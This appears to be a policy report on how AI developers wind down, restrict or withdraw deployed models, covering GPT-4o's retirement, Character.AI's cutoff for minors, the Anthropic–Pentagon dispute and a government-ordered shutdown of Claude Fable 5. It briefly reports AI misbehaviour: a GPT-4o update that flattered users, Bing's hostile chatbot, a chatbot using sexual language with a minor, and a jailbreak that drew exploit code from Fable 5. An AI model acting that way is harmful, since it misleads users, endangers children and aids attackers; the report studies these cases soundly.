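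When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it gave organisations more time than individuals. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using the model in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks after everyone else lost access. The extension helped companies that had tools to rebuild. Individuals who relied on GPT-4o for comfort got no extension, and when they reopened old conversations, a newer model answered. OpenAI set the deadlines by account type, which is a poor guide to how much people would suffer from losing the model.

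### Character.AI closes chat to minors

Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, had a much stronger reason to act, because it had been sued several times over claims that it endangered children. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). During the transition, it limited them to two hours a day at first, then lowered the limit. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the change affected about 10 per cent of the app's 20 million users.

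Character.AI recognised that ending minors' access to its chatbots could hurt people. Working with the nonprofit ConnectSafely, it consulted teenagers on how to announce the change, gave them time to download their chats and apologised to them, according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*. It also arranged for two outside services, Koko and ThroughLine, to help users at risk. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* noted that minors could still read their old conversations after the cutoff.

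A bioethics professor at Berkeley warned that some children might harm themselves when access ended and asked California for a public service announcement, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. The California Department of Public Health publicised mental health services for young people beforehand, but acknowledged that experts were still assessing the likely effects of the cutoff.

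Some teenagers took the change badly. One said they had cried for days, and another had used the app for comfort when they couldn't talk to friends or a therapist (WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*). These accounts can't show whether four weeks of shrinking limits hurt them less than a sudden cutoff would have.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) gives a broader view, based on 3,930 Reddit posts about several chatbots. A classifier had judged the posts likely to come from teenagers. Some users accepted protections for minors, including a ban on sexual material, but objected to losing emotional and creative support as well. They wanted alternatives and time to adjust. Others described why continuing the service was also dangerous. One reported that a chatbot kept using sexual language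 after they told it they were underage.

Character.AI was right not to exempt existing users, who needed protection as much as new ones. Its gradual exit was better than Replika's sudden one. But for teenagers who had used the characters for comfort, the videos and stories it offered instead were a poor substitute.

### Dependents as a shield and as an excuse

A harmful customer can use the people who depend on the service as an argument against winding it down. Suppose the interior ministry adds a feature that warns guards when a detainee seems suicidal. When the developer tries to stop supplying updates, the ministry replies that detainees could die. If that reply always prevented a wind-down, every harmful customer would have a reason to make vulnerable people depend on the service.

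Ignoring the detainees would punish them for the ministry's conduct. The developer should try to separate the two uses, updating the suicide warnings for a limited time while refusing any update that improves emotion inference in interviews. It should also ask the ministry to let independent doctors check that detainees rely on the feature and plan a replacement. A ministry that refuses is probably more interested in keeping the model than in protecting detainees. If the uses can't be separated, the developer has to compare the harms and should focus on getting the detainees human supervision.

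Developers can also exploit people who depend on a service by encouraging their attachment and then citing it as a reason not to change. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, told reporters that when teenagers struggled to log off Character.AI, the technology had "worked exactly as designed". Namvarpour and colleagues quote a user whose character seemed upset whenever the user said they were leaving. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) raises the possibility that companies keep such systems running longer than is technically optimal because users are attached to them. A company that does this also keeps collecting subscriptions.

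Because the developer helped create the dependence, users have a stronger claim to its help, but this doesn't entitle the developer to continue the deployment. A developer that says it needs more time for its users' sake should stop accepting new users and remove any feature that discourages people from leaving. It should also give up the profit from the delay, for example by spending it on support. If it isn't willing to do that, outsiders have good reason to doubt that the delay is for the users' sake.

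Developers would be equally wrong to dismiss people who depend on the service as addicts whose wishes don't count. About 13 per cent of the posts that made demands in Wu's study objected to this stigma. An adult may have considered the risks of an AI companion and decided it was worth having. A developer can still decide to stop providing it, but should treat that person's loss as real.

### Comparing the remedies

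| Remedy | What it can preserve | When it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow exception | The protective use itself | That use needs the same data or capability that led to the ban |
| Bridging access | Time to replace the service | Nobody is building a replacement |
| Data export | Records, instructions and conversations | People need the model's behaviour |
| Help with moving | A working substitute | No other service is good enough |
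| Human support | Safety and comfort during the change | The developer can't find the people who need it |
| Keeping retired weights | The chance to reverse a mistake | The model itself is too dangerous to restore |

A narrow exception is the best of these options when it works, because people who depend on the service lose nothing. Meta faced a difficult case in November 2021, when it announced that it would close Facebook's face recognition system and delete more than a billion people's face templates. The system supplied names for the automatic photo descriptions that blind users hear. Meta said the descriptions named people in about 4 per cent of photos. After the closure, blind users would still hear how many people were in a photo, but not their names.

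Microsoft had an easier choice when it kept face analysis for its accessibility app, because describing a stranger's face doesn't require a database of names. Meta couldn't name people in photos without keeping the face templates that the public worried about. It could have asked users to consent again, this time only to being named for blind friends. This would have preserved some of the benefit with a much smaller database, though Meta would still have had to protect that database and resist finding new uses for it. In October 2024, Meta began testing face recognition again, to catch scam advertisements and help people recover their accounts.

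Data export is cheaper for a developer, but it may preserve little of what people value. In April 2026, China adopted rules for companion-like services that require providers to let users copy their chats and to announce closures in advance where possible, but set no minimum notice. The rules took effect on 15 July. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, compared how companies withdrew user-made characters around that date. ByteDance's Doubao said users could view and save their chat histories for three months after the shutdown, while Alibaba's Qianwen ended access to histories when it ended the service.

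Yuan and colleagues also analysed 89 discussion threads on the Chinese platform RedNote. Some users moved their records to another service and found that their companion could still converse naturally about the past. Others said it had become a stranger, or that it invented shared memories. One person who was advised to rebuild a companion at home replied that they had no computer. Volunteers helped strangers sort and save their records, which the companies could have done themselves. A developer should offer export in nearly every case but shouldn't count it as a replacement.

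Keeping a model's weights gives a developer a way to correct a mistaken withdrawal. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, partly out of concern for the models' welfare. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process (Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). Storing weights doesn't give users access, however. To restore a service quickly, a developer must also keep the software and settings that made the model behave as it did, and have computers available to run it.

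Telling users that a model might return can also hurt them. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that people who saw a change as reversible and blamed the platform could get stuck trying to fix it, while a clear ending that users had chosen themselves helped them find closure. In the experiment where a way back reduced mourning, users could return to the old version immediately, which is different from a vague hope of return. Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", which is honest but gives an attached user nothing to plan around. A developer should tell companion users either how to get the old model back or to treat the ending as final, even if it keeps the weights.

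### The hospital tool

A medical exception to the ban will protect the patients only if the hospital can show that the tool works. If the hospital can't, and nurses have cut their rounds because they trust the tool, patients whose distress the tool misses are already in danger. The patients' dependence is then a poor reason to continue the service, though it is a reason to end it carefully.

The hospital should restore the human checks before the developer removes the tool. Nurses can use observational pain scales, which score signs such as grimacing, movement and muscle tension in patients who can't describe their pain. For a few weeks, the hospital could use both the scales and the tool on one ward and investigate every disagreement between them. It could then switch off the alerts there and move to the next ward. The developer should keep the tool available until the last ward has changed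 over, but with a fixed end date so that the hospital doesn't put off hiring.

Exporting the alert records would help the hospital train staff and test another supplier's product, but patients in pain would still need someone to notice them in the meantime. The developer should therefore spend more on nursing hours and on help with moving. The hospital also has a duty to its patients and should pay part of the cost, especially if it cut the rounds without a backup plan. The developer should pay more if it marketed the tool for this purpose or knew that the hospital was using it to replace staff.

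The developer should also keep the exact version of the model the hospital used ready to run for some months after the last ward switches over. The developer and the hospital should agree beforehand on when to restore it, such as if nurses find more patients who have been in distress for a long time. But if the tool proved unreliable, restoring it would only bring back false confidence, and the money would be better spent on another nurse.

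## Using leverage before leaving

The developer and the hospital in the invented case both want somebody to notice patients in pain, so the two can plan an exit together. But the interior ministry wants to keep doing what the developer now forbids. The Guiding Principles tell a company in that position to try to change the other party's conduct before leaving. Whether the attempt is worth making depends on how much leverage the company has.

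### Where a developer's leverage comes from

The United Nations lists several sources of leverage, including direct control over the other party, the terms of the contract, how much of the other party's business comes from the company, and the ability to offer future business or training. A company may also have leverage because its name improves the other party's reputation, or because it can persuade other companies or a government to act.

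An AI developer's most obvious source of leverage is control of access. If it hosts the model, it can switch off the call-centre company's stress scores tomorrow, and the company knows this. It cannot switch off the ministry's copy, but it can still withhold future models, as OpenAI did with Cursor. That threat becomes stronger as the customer's old model falls behind, unless a rival offers an equally good new one.

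A developer can offer technical support as well as threaten to withdraw it. The ministry may need help fitting the model to new recording equipment, and the developer could agree to help if the model is used only for transcription and officers stop scoring emotions. Customers often agree more readily to a change that leaves them with something useful.

Publicity is harder to use well. A call-centre company that sells to banks may give way to avoid explaining itself to them. A ministry may not care, or may treat a public complaint as hostility and stop talking to the developer.

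Developers would have the most leverage if they could act jointly with competitors, because a customer can't avoid a limit that every good supplier imposes. But each competitor gains by breaking the agreement, and competition law restricts agreements about whom to serve. Developers can more safely support a public standard or ask legislators for a rule that binds all of them.

Most forms of this leverage are strongest before the parties sign a contract. The United Nations advises a company considering a partner with a record of abuse to ask first whether it could prevent further abuse connected to its own products, and to write the means of doing so into the contract. It adds that such terms mean little without evidence that the partner is willing and able to meet them.

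### The United Nations' decision table

The United Nations has a table of choices for a company linked to harm that it did not cause or contribute to. The choices depend on the company's leverage and on whether the relationship is "crucial", meaning essential to the company and hard to replace.

| | The company has leverage | The company lacks leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial relationship | Reduce the risk that the abuse continues. If that fails, proceed as if leverage were lacking | Try to gain leverage and use it. If that fails, consider ending the relationship, or show what efforts it has made and accept the consequences of staying |
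| Relationship not crucial | Try to reduce the risk. If that fails, take steps to end the relationship | Look for reasonable ways to gain leverage. If there are none, or they fail, consider ending the relationship |

The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see a change. A company that stays while the abuse continues must be able to show that it is still trying to reduce it, and must accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences.

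The table suits a clothing brand that can buy a particular fabric from only one mill. It fits a developer's customers poorly, because they usually provide only money, so almost all of them fall into the bottom row. A developer might count anyone who provides a large share of its revenue as "crucial", but then it would give the most latitude to whoever paid the most. The definition does fit a few cases, such as Amazon and Google, which sell Anthropic's Claude and also provide computing power that Anthropic relies on.

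More often the customer needs the developer, which gives the developer leverage but also makes that leverage dangerous to use. The hospital would agree to almost anything to keep its distress detector, but the developer can't decently threaten to switch it off, because patients would suffer if the hospital refused and the developer followed through. The call-centre company needs its stress scores less, so a threat to remove them is weaker but much easier to carry out. With customers, a developer should instead ask who would be hurt if it left.

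### The argument for staying

The argument for staying has four premises:

1. The customer will carry on with the harmful use whether or not the developer leaves.
2. The supplier that takes over will impose fewer limits.
3. By staying, the developer can change what the customer does.
4. Leaving would end that influence.

If all four hold, the people being harmed are better off if the developer stays.

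The premises are hard to combine. If the customer can easily replace the developer, it has little reason to meet the developer's demands. If it can't, the developer has real influence, but leaving might then stop the harm. The argument is strongest when the developer's influence doesn't depend on threatening to leave, for instance when its engineers work alongside the customer's and can remove the harmful feature from the design. It is weakest when the developer claims to be engaging with the customer but just sells access and never sees how it is used.

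A developer may still have influence over a customer after leaving. It can state the conditions under which it would return, and a customer that wants its models back has a reason to consider those conditions.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Sources in the unit said officers had used the archive to research targets for air strikes. Microsoft had said in May that its reviews had found no evidence to date that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

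Nine days after the report, Microsoft announced a new review by an outside law firm. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft relied on its own business records because its privacy commitments stopped it from reading the customer's files. It disabled particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, saying that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and the rest of its business with the Israeli military. Employees who had campaigned against the contracts wanted it to end all of them.

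By the time of the shutoff, 50 days after the August article, the archive had reportedly gone. The Guardian's sources said the unit moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data centre within days of the article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. The claim about Amazon comes from unnamed intelligence sources. If they were right, the case supports the premise that the customer will carry on, and it shows how fast a customer can replace a service as standard as storage.

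The case gives much less support to the idea that a supplier can change a customer's conduct by staying. Microsoft had supplied the unit for years, apparently without knowing what the unit was storing, and a company can't press a customer to stop something it doesn't know about. Microsoft found out from reporters, whose report led to the review.

Microsoft's partial exit was still better than doing nothing. Microsoft stopped taking part in the surveillance it had found, and it kept some leverage over the military because the military had other Microsoft services to lose. Whether Microsoft has used that leverage isn't public.

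### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, by contrast, the customer wanted to remove a long-standing rule of the developer's. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one and allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, as Judge Rita Lin recounted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

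Anthropic had little control over how the Pentagon used Claude. Judge Lin found it undisputed that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was running there. The two limits were only promises in a contract. But the Pentagon valued the model, which gave Anthropic some bargaining power. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

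Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to do so, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later.

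The civilian agencies had no such transition. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately. On 2 March, three days after the order to stop, the health department told staff to work out what depended on Claude and what might replace it.

The military needed its six months to replace Claude. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reports that US forces used Claude in the Iran war after the ban. *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to another model. Staff had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews. An expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

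*The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. An internal memo of 5 March had allowed 180 days for the change, which ran out at the start of September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported remarks by Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic. According to Michael, about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved by 10 September. He told reporters that Maven, which Palantir took over after Google left, had switched "months ago", and that its users liked the newer ChatGPT models better and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael had an interest in making the change sound easy, but he also called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, which amounts to admitting that Anthropic had some leverage.

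The Pentagon had made the designation under two statutes, and two courts reached opposite results on it. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled largely for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process, although the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

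On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable after Anthropic's refusal, and cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer had argued in May that a government unhappy with a model could simply not buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

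The Pentagon carried on without Anthropic, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. It is less certain whether the substitutes impose weaker limits. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", but he was describing a rival. Google's later contract mentions the same two uses in wording that experts thought unenforceable. The case shows that the military could replace Claude's abilities, but there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used any company's model for either purpose, so it doesn't show that the feared harm followed.

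Anthropic's influence came closer to working than the public insults suggested. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract terms and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic also kept some influence after the break, since a customer that has dropped one model may still want the next. In April, officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it.

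Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A developer that presses a government should expect retaliation well beyond the contract in dispute, and after the September ruling it can't count on the courts to prevent that retaliation. It can't count on its competitors either. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they did so in their personal capacities, while their employers supplied the Pentagon.

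### When staying prevents more harm

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. Count the harm from a customer's use as 1 if nothing changes. A developer that stays has a chance *p* of changing the customer's conduct, and success would remove a share *r* of the harm, so on average staying prevents *p·r*. If the developer leaves, there is a chance *s* that the customer finds a full substitute and carries on exactly as before. Otherwise the harm stops. Leaving therefore prevents 1 − *s* on average. Ignoring delay, staying prevents more harm when:

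*p·r* > 1 − *s*

Suppose the developer has a 30 per cent chance of changing its customer's behaviour, and success would halve the harm. Staying then prevents an expected 15 per cent of the harm (0.3 × 0.5). If there is a 90 per cent chance that someone else would fully replace the developer, leaving prevents only 10 per cent, so staying is better. If that chance is 70 per cent, leaving prevents 30 per cent, twice as much as staying. The two options are equal at 85 per cent. A developer with only a modest chance of changing its customer's behaviour must be very confident that someone else would take over to justify staying.

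That confidence depends on what other developers do. If three rivals could do the work and each independently has an even chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 per cent, and staying is slightly better. If each has only a 30 per cent chance, the figure falls to about 66 per cent and leaving is clearly better. A developer might therefore prevent more harm by persuading its rivals to adopt the same limit than by arguing with the customer.

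The developer can also try for a while and then leave if it fails. Suppose the harm would otherwise last 24 months, and an attempt takes *t* months and changes nothing until it ends. The plan prevents:

(1 − *t*/24) × [*p·r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)]

With a 70 per cent chance of a substitute, the part in square brackets is 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.36. A two-month attempt prevents 0.33, more than the 0.30 from leaving today, but a six-month attempt prevents only 0.27. The attempt is worth making if it takes less than four months. Once the attempt has failed and the developer has no further hope of success, staying prevents nothing, so leaving is better unless a substitute is certain.

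The time a customer needs to find a substitute usually favours leaving, provided the service stops before the replacement is ready. A customer that loses a model and needs six months to replace it can't do the harm in the meantime. The Pentagon kept Claude throughout its transition, so it had no period without a model. A developer that gives enough notice for a smooth change loses this benefit, which is another reason to end the harmful use early even when the rest of the service continues.

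The formula assumes that a substitute would be equally harmful. A more harmful one would strengthen the case for staying. A larger problem is that the developer has to estimate *p* and *s* itself and has a financial incentive to set both high.

### What companies said about staying in Russia

The invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave thousands of companies a reason to make this kind of estimate. In July 2023, 56 per cent of the companies that the Kyiv School of Economics tracked still intended to remain in Russia. B4Ukraine and its partners examined the explanations of companies that stayed. Most gave reasons of six kinds: they supplied essential goods, had to protect employees, would benefit Russia by leaving, feared expropriation, couldn't find a responsible buyer or faced legal barriers. The coalition campaigns for companies to leave, so it had a motive to reject these explanations,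 but it named the companies and checked several of their claims against their conduct.

Six of the twenty companies with the highest revenue in Russia, among them PepsiCo and Mars, claimed to supply essential goods. That claim would be justified for life-saving medicine that nobody makes in Russia, but not for sweets. Mondelez and Unilever, which both sell confectionery, relied on it while their Russian profits rose sharply from the previous year. Arla, Dr. Oetker and McCain also sold food in Russia but left.

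Companies that cited concern for their Russian employees could still end up helping to conscript them. Russian law required employers to register staff for military service and help deliver call-up papers. Knauf, a building-materials company that stressed its duty to 4,000 local workers, confirmed that it complied. Raiffeisen, an Austrian bank, asked for an exemption for an employee, who was then killed at the front. Other companies protected their staff in different ways, such as Deutsche Telekom, which offered its Russian employees the chance to work abroad.

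Unilever and the insulation maker Rockwool used a version of the substitution argument, saying that the Russian state would gain if they left their businesses behind. B4Ukraine replied that a factory is worth much less without its owner's technology and expertise, which some departing companies refused to hand over. An AI developer could make the same distinction, since the ministry would keep its copy of the model but lose the engineers who know how to improve it.

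None of the six common reasons companies gave for staying was that they could change the Russian government's conduct. They pointed to the people who depended on them and to what would happen if they left, but few showed that they had looked into either. When the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre asked 400 companies about their due diligence in Russia and Ukraine, 115 responded and only 43 answered any of the questions. Failing to answer doesn't prove that a company did no due diligence, but a company that had carefully compared the harms of staying and leaving would have had something to send.

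B4Ukraine recommended that companies publish what they still supply and why each item is essential, and keep checking whether a local competitor or an aid organisation could supply it instead. A developer that calls its service essential could do this for each feature, assessing the ministry's suicide warnings separately from its emotion scores.

The coalition also warned that a company can go from being linked to someone else's harm to contributing to it. The Russian conscription law deepened employers' involvement in this way even though they had changed nothing themselves. The same could happen to an AI developer if a government ordered it to hand over users' conversations.

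### Complicity

Even an honest estimate of how much harm happens does not account for who does it. Bernard Williams imagined a case like this in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will get the job and do it faster. A simple count of consequences favours accepting, but Williams thought this ignored each person's special responsibility for what he himself does.

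Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who knowingly take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it even if their own part made no difference. Otherwise, if a customer had five willing suppliers, each could excuse itself by pointing to the other four, and nobody would be responsible.

But if staying would spare some of the people in the ministry's interview rooms, a developer that leaves to avoid complicity makes them worse off. Unlike George, a company has no conscience to protect, though its engineers do. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin took a middle position in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), arguing that complicity is wrong to a degree that depends on how much someone contributes and what they know, and that a large enough good can sometimes outweigh that wrong. They had in mind aid agencies that feed refugees in camps run by killers.

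The Guiding Principles limit that reasoning, since a good chance of persuading a customer doesn't excuse contributing to the abuse in the meantime. If the developer's engineers tuned the model for the ministry's interviews, they must stop that work now. The developer can then use the calculation to help decide whether to keep supplying the ministry with other things, such as transcription, to keep some influence. But it can't justify improving the emotion scores for another year on the grounds that a competitor would have improved them more.

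### Keeping a decision to stay honest

A developer that stays to use its leverage should tell the customer exactly what has to change. Asking for "responsible use" is too vague, because the customer can claim to be doing that already. The developer should ask the ministry to stop running the model on interview recordings and to let an independent inspector examine the logs on the ministry's machines. In return, the developer could offer to keep updating the model for other purposes.

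The developer should also set a deadline before the talks begin, since it will be tempted to extend one set later. The example suggests months rather than years, and severe harm should shorten the period further. A good deadline coincides with something the customer needs, such as the next update. Until then, the developer should freeze the deployment, as it would under a temporary exemption, or the customer will gain by dragging out the talks.

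Someone outside both organisations should report on the result. Microsoft learned what was on its servers from journalists, and Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, so a developer's assurance that a customer has reformed may be very weak evidence. The developer should publish its demands and deadline where it safely can. If publishing them would endanger people or wreck the talks, it could give them confidentially to a national human rights body or another independent monitor, with permission to publish once the deadline passes. If the ministry won't admit an inspector, the developer can't tell whether its influence is working, and it should leave on the date it set.

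## When a deployed model must be withdrawn at once

If testers find that a released model can teach a novice to make a dangerous pathogen, the developer has to fix, restrict or withdraw it, because customers can't solve the problem by changing how they use it.

Developers are supposed to decide in advance, in their safety frameworks, which of these they will do. The leading American developers explain at length when they will release a new model, but they commit to much less about what they will do if a released model turns out to be dangerous.

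### What the safety frameworks promise

Anthropic used to make the most definite promise. The version of its policy that took effect in May 2025 required it to act promptly if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could immediately provide. It would start with interim measures, such as blocking some answers, using a weaker model for the dangerous subject, or making its monitoring more sensitive. Among the measures that were safe enough, it would choose whichever changed customers' experience least. If interim measures weren't enough, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready.

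Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), does not require the company to withdraw a released model. The company must publish a report every three to six months on the risks of all its public models and explain whether the benefits justify them. It says it will keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. It also says it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this is not a commitment the public can hold it to.

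Anthropic justified the change by arguing that one careful developer can't make the world safe alone, and that if it stops while others continue, the least careful companies determine how fast AI advances. This is a serious argument about training new models, but a weaker reason not to promise withdrawal, since a developer can usually serve customers with an older model for a few weeks without falling far behind.

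OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) mainly covers the release of new models. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches the next level, "Critical", needs safeguards even during development. For models already in use, OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to the Critical level. OpenAI needed those responses sixteen months later, and on 18 August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

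Google DeepMind published the latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. The company commits to detecting dangerous levels of capability "throughout the model lifecycle" and preparing plans to reduce the risk, so it must keep testing models after release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, describes the new governance section as thin and argues that the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

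Vague wording may partly be a response to the law. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers up to $1 million for each breach of their own published frameworks. That gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer "would strongly consider" over "will".

### Corrections short of withdrawal

The idea that developers should plan a range of responses goes back to *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They adapted the way security teams prepare for cyberattacks. A developer could block certain users, limit how often people can use the model, remove a capability, forbid a risky application, or shut the model down. They wanted developers to prepare these responses before release and keep enough control over access to the model to carry them out.

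Developers have already used some measures milder than withdrawal. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to five exchanges per conversation after long conversations made it erratic and sometimes hostile. Everyone kept access to the service, but people with long tasks had to keep starting new conversations.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Within days it changed the model's instructions, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version. Users had no notice of the reversal but hardly needed any, because they had used the restored model the week before. A developer that keeps the last safe version ready to run can therefore act much faster than one that has already dismantled it.

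A developer can also avoid a full withdrawal by restricting who can use the model. Suppose the hospital's distress detector, which watches patients' faces, runs on the model that can help with pathogens. The developer could close the model to the public and keep it running for the hospital through an interface that accepts only video and returns only an alert, so nobody could use it to ask about viruses. A new customer with an equally narrow use should be able to get the same access.

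### European powers over released models

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Before making a request, the Commission may hold talks with the provider, and it can accept a binding promise of safeguards instead.

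The Act defines withdrawal as stopping an AI system from reaching new customers, and recall as getting it back from existing customers or disabling it. In the invented case, the developer could easily withdraw the interior ministry's model from sale, but it would need the ministry's help to recall the copy.

National authorities can also order the provider of a dangerous AI system to correct, withdraw or recall it, and must set a deadline of no more than 15 working days. This deadline limits how long the provider can take, for the benefit of people other than its customers, whereas contracts and retirement policies usually guarantee customers a minimum period of notice.

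The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further than the companies' own frameworks. Developers that sign its safety chapter, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have, promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary, then add safeguards and reassess the risks. Anthropic has dropped its own promise to de-deploy an unsafe model, but it remains committed to something similar in Europe because it signed the code. The code's main weakness is that each developer largely sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

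### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government ordered the most dramatic withdrawal so far. The episode shows what happens when customers get no notice, but not what a developer would have chosen.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

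At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that took effect immediately. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers the same day. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) described this as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

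Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) apologised to customers and said the order recalled a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available, but these were not always as good. A writer at the technology site ServeTheHome had a software project "stopped in its tracks" because the older Opus models did the work much less accurately. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of users.

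Customers probably avoided much disruption because Fable 5 had been out for only three days. Few could have retrained staff around it or dismantled what they used before. A year later, the same order would have disrupted products and workplaces built on the model. The mild consequences in June are therefore poor evidence that developers can safely withdraw an established model overnight.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. The directive gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the trick, known as a jailbreak, essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and didn't unlock hacking help in general. Anthropic argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that applying the same standard to everyone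 would halt nearly all new releases.

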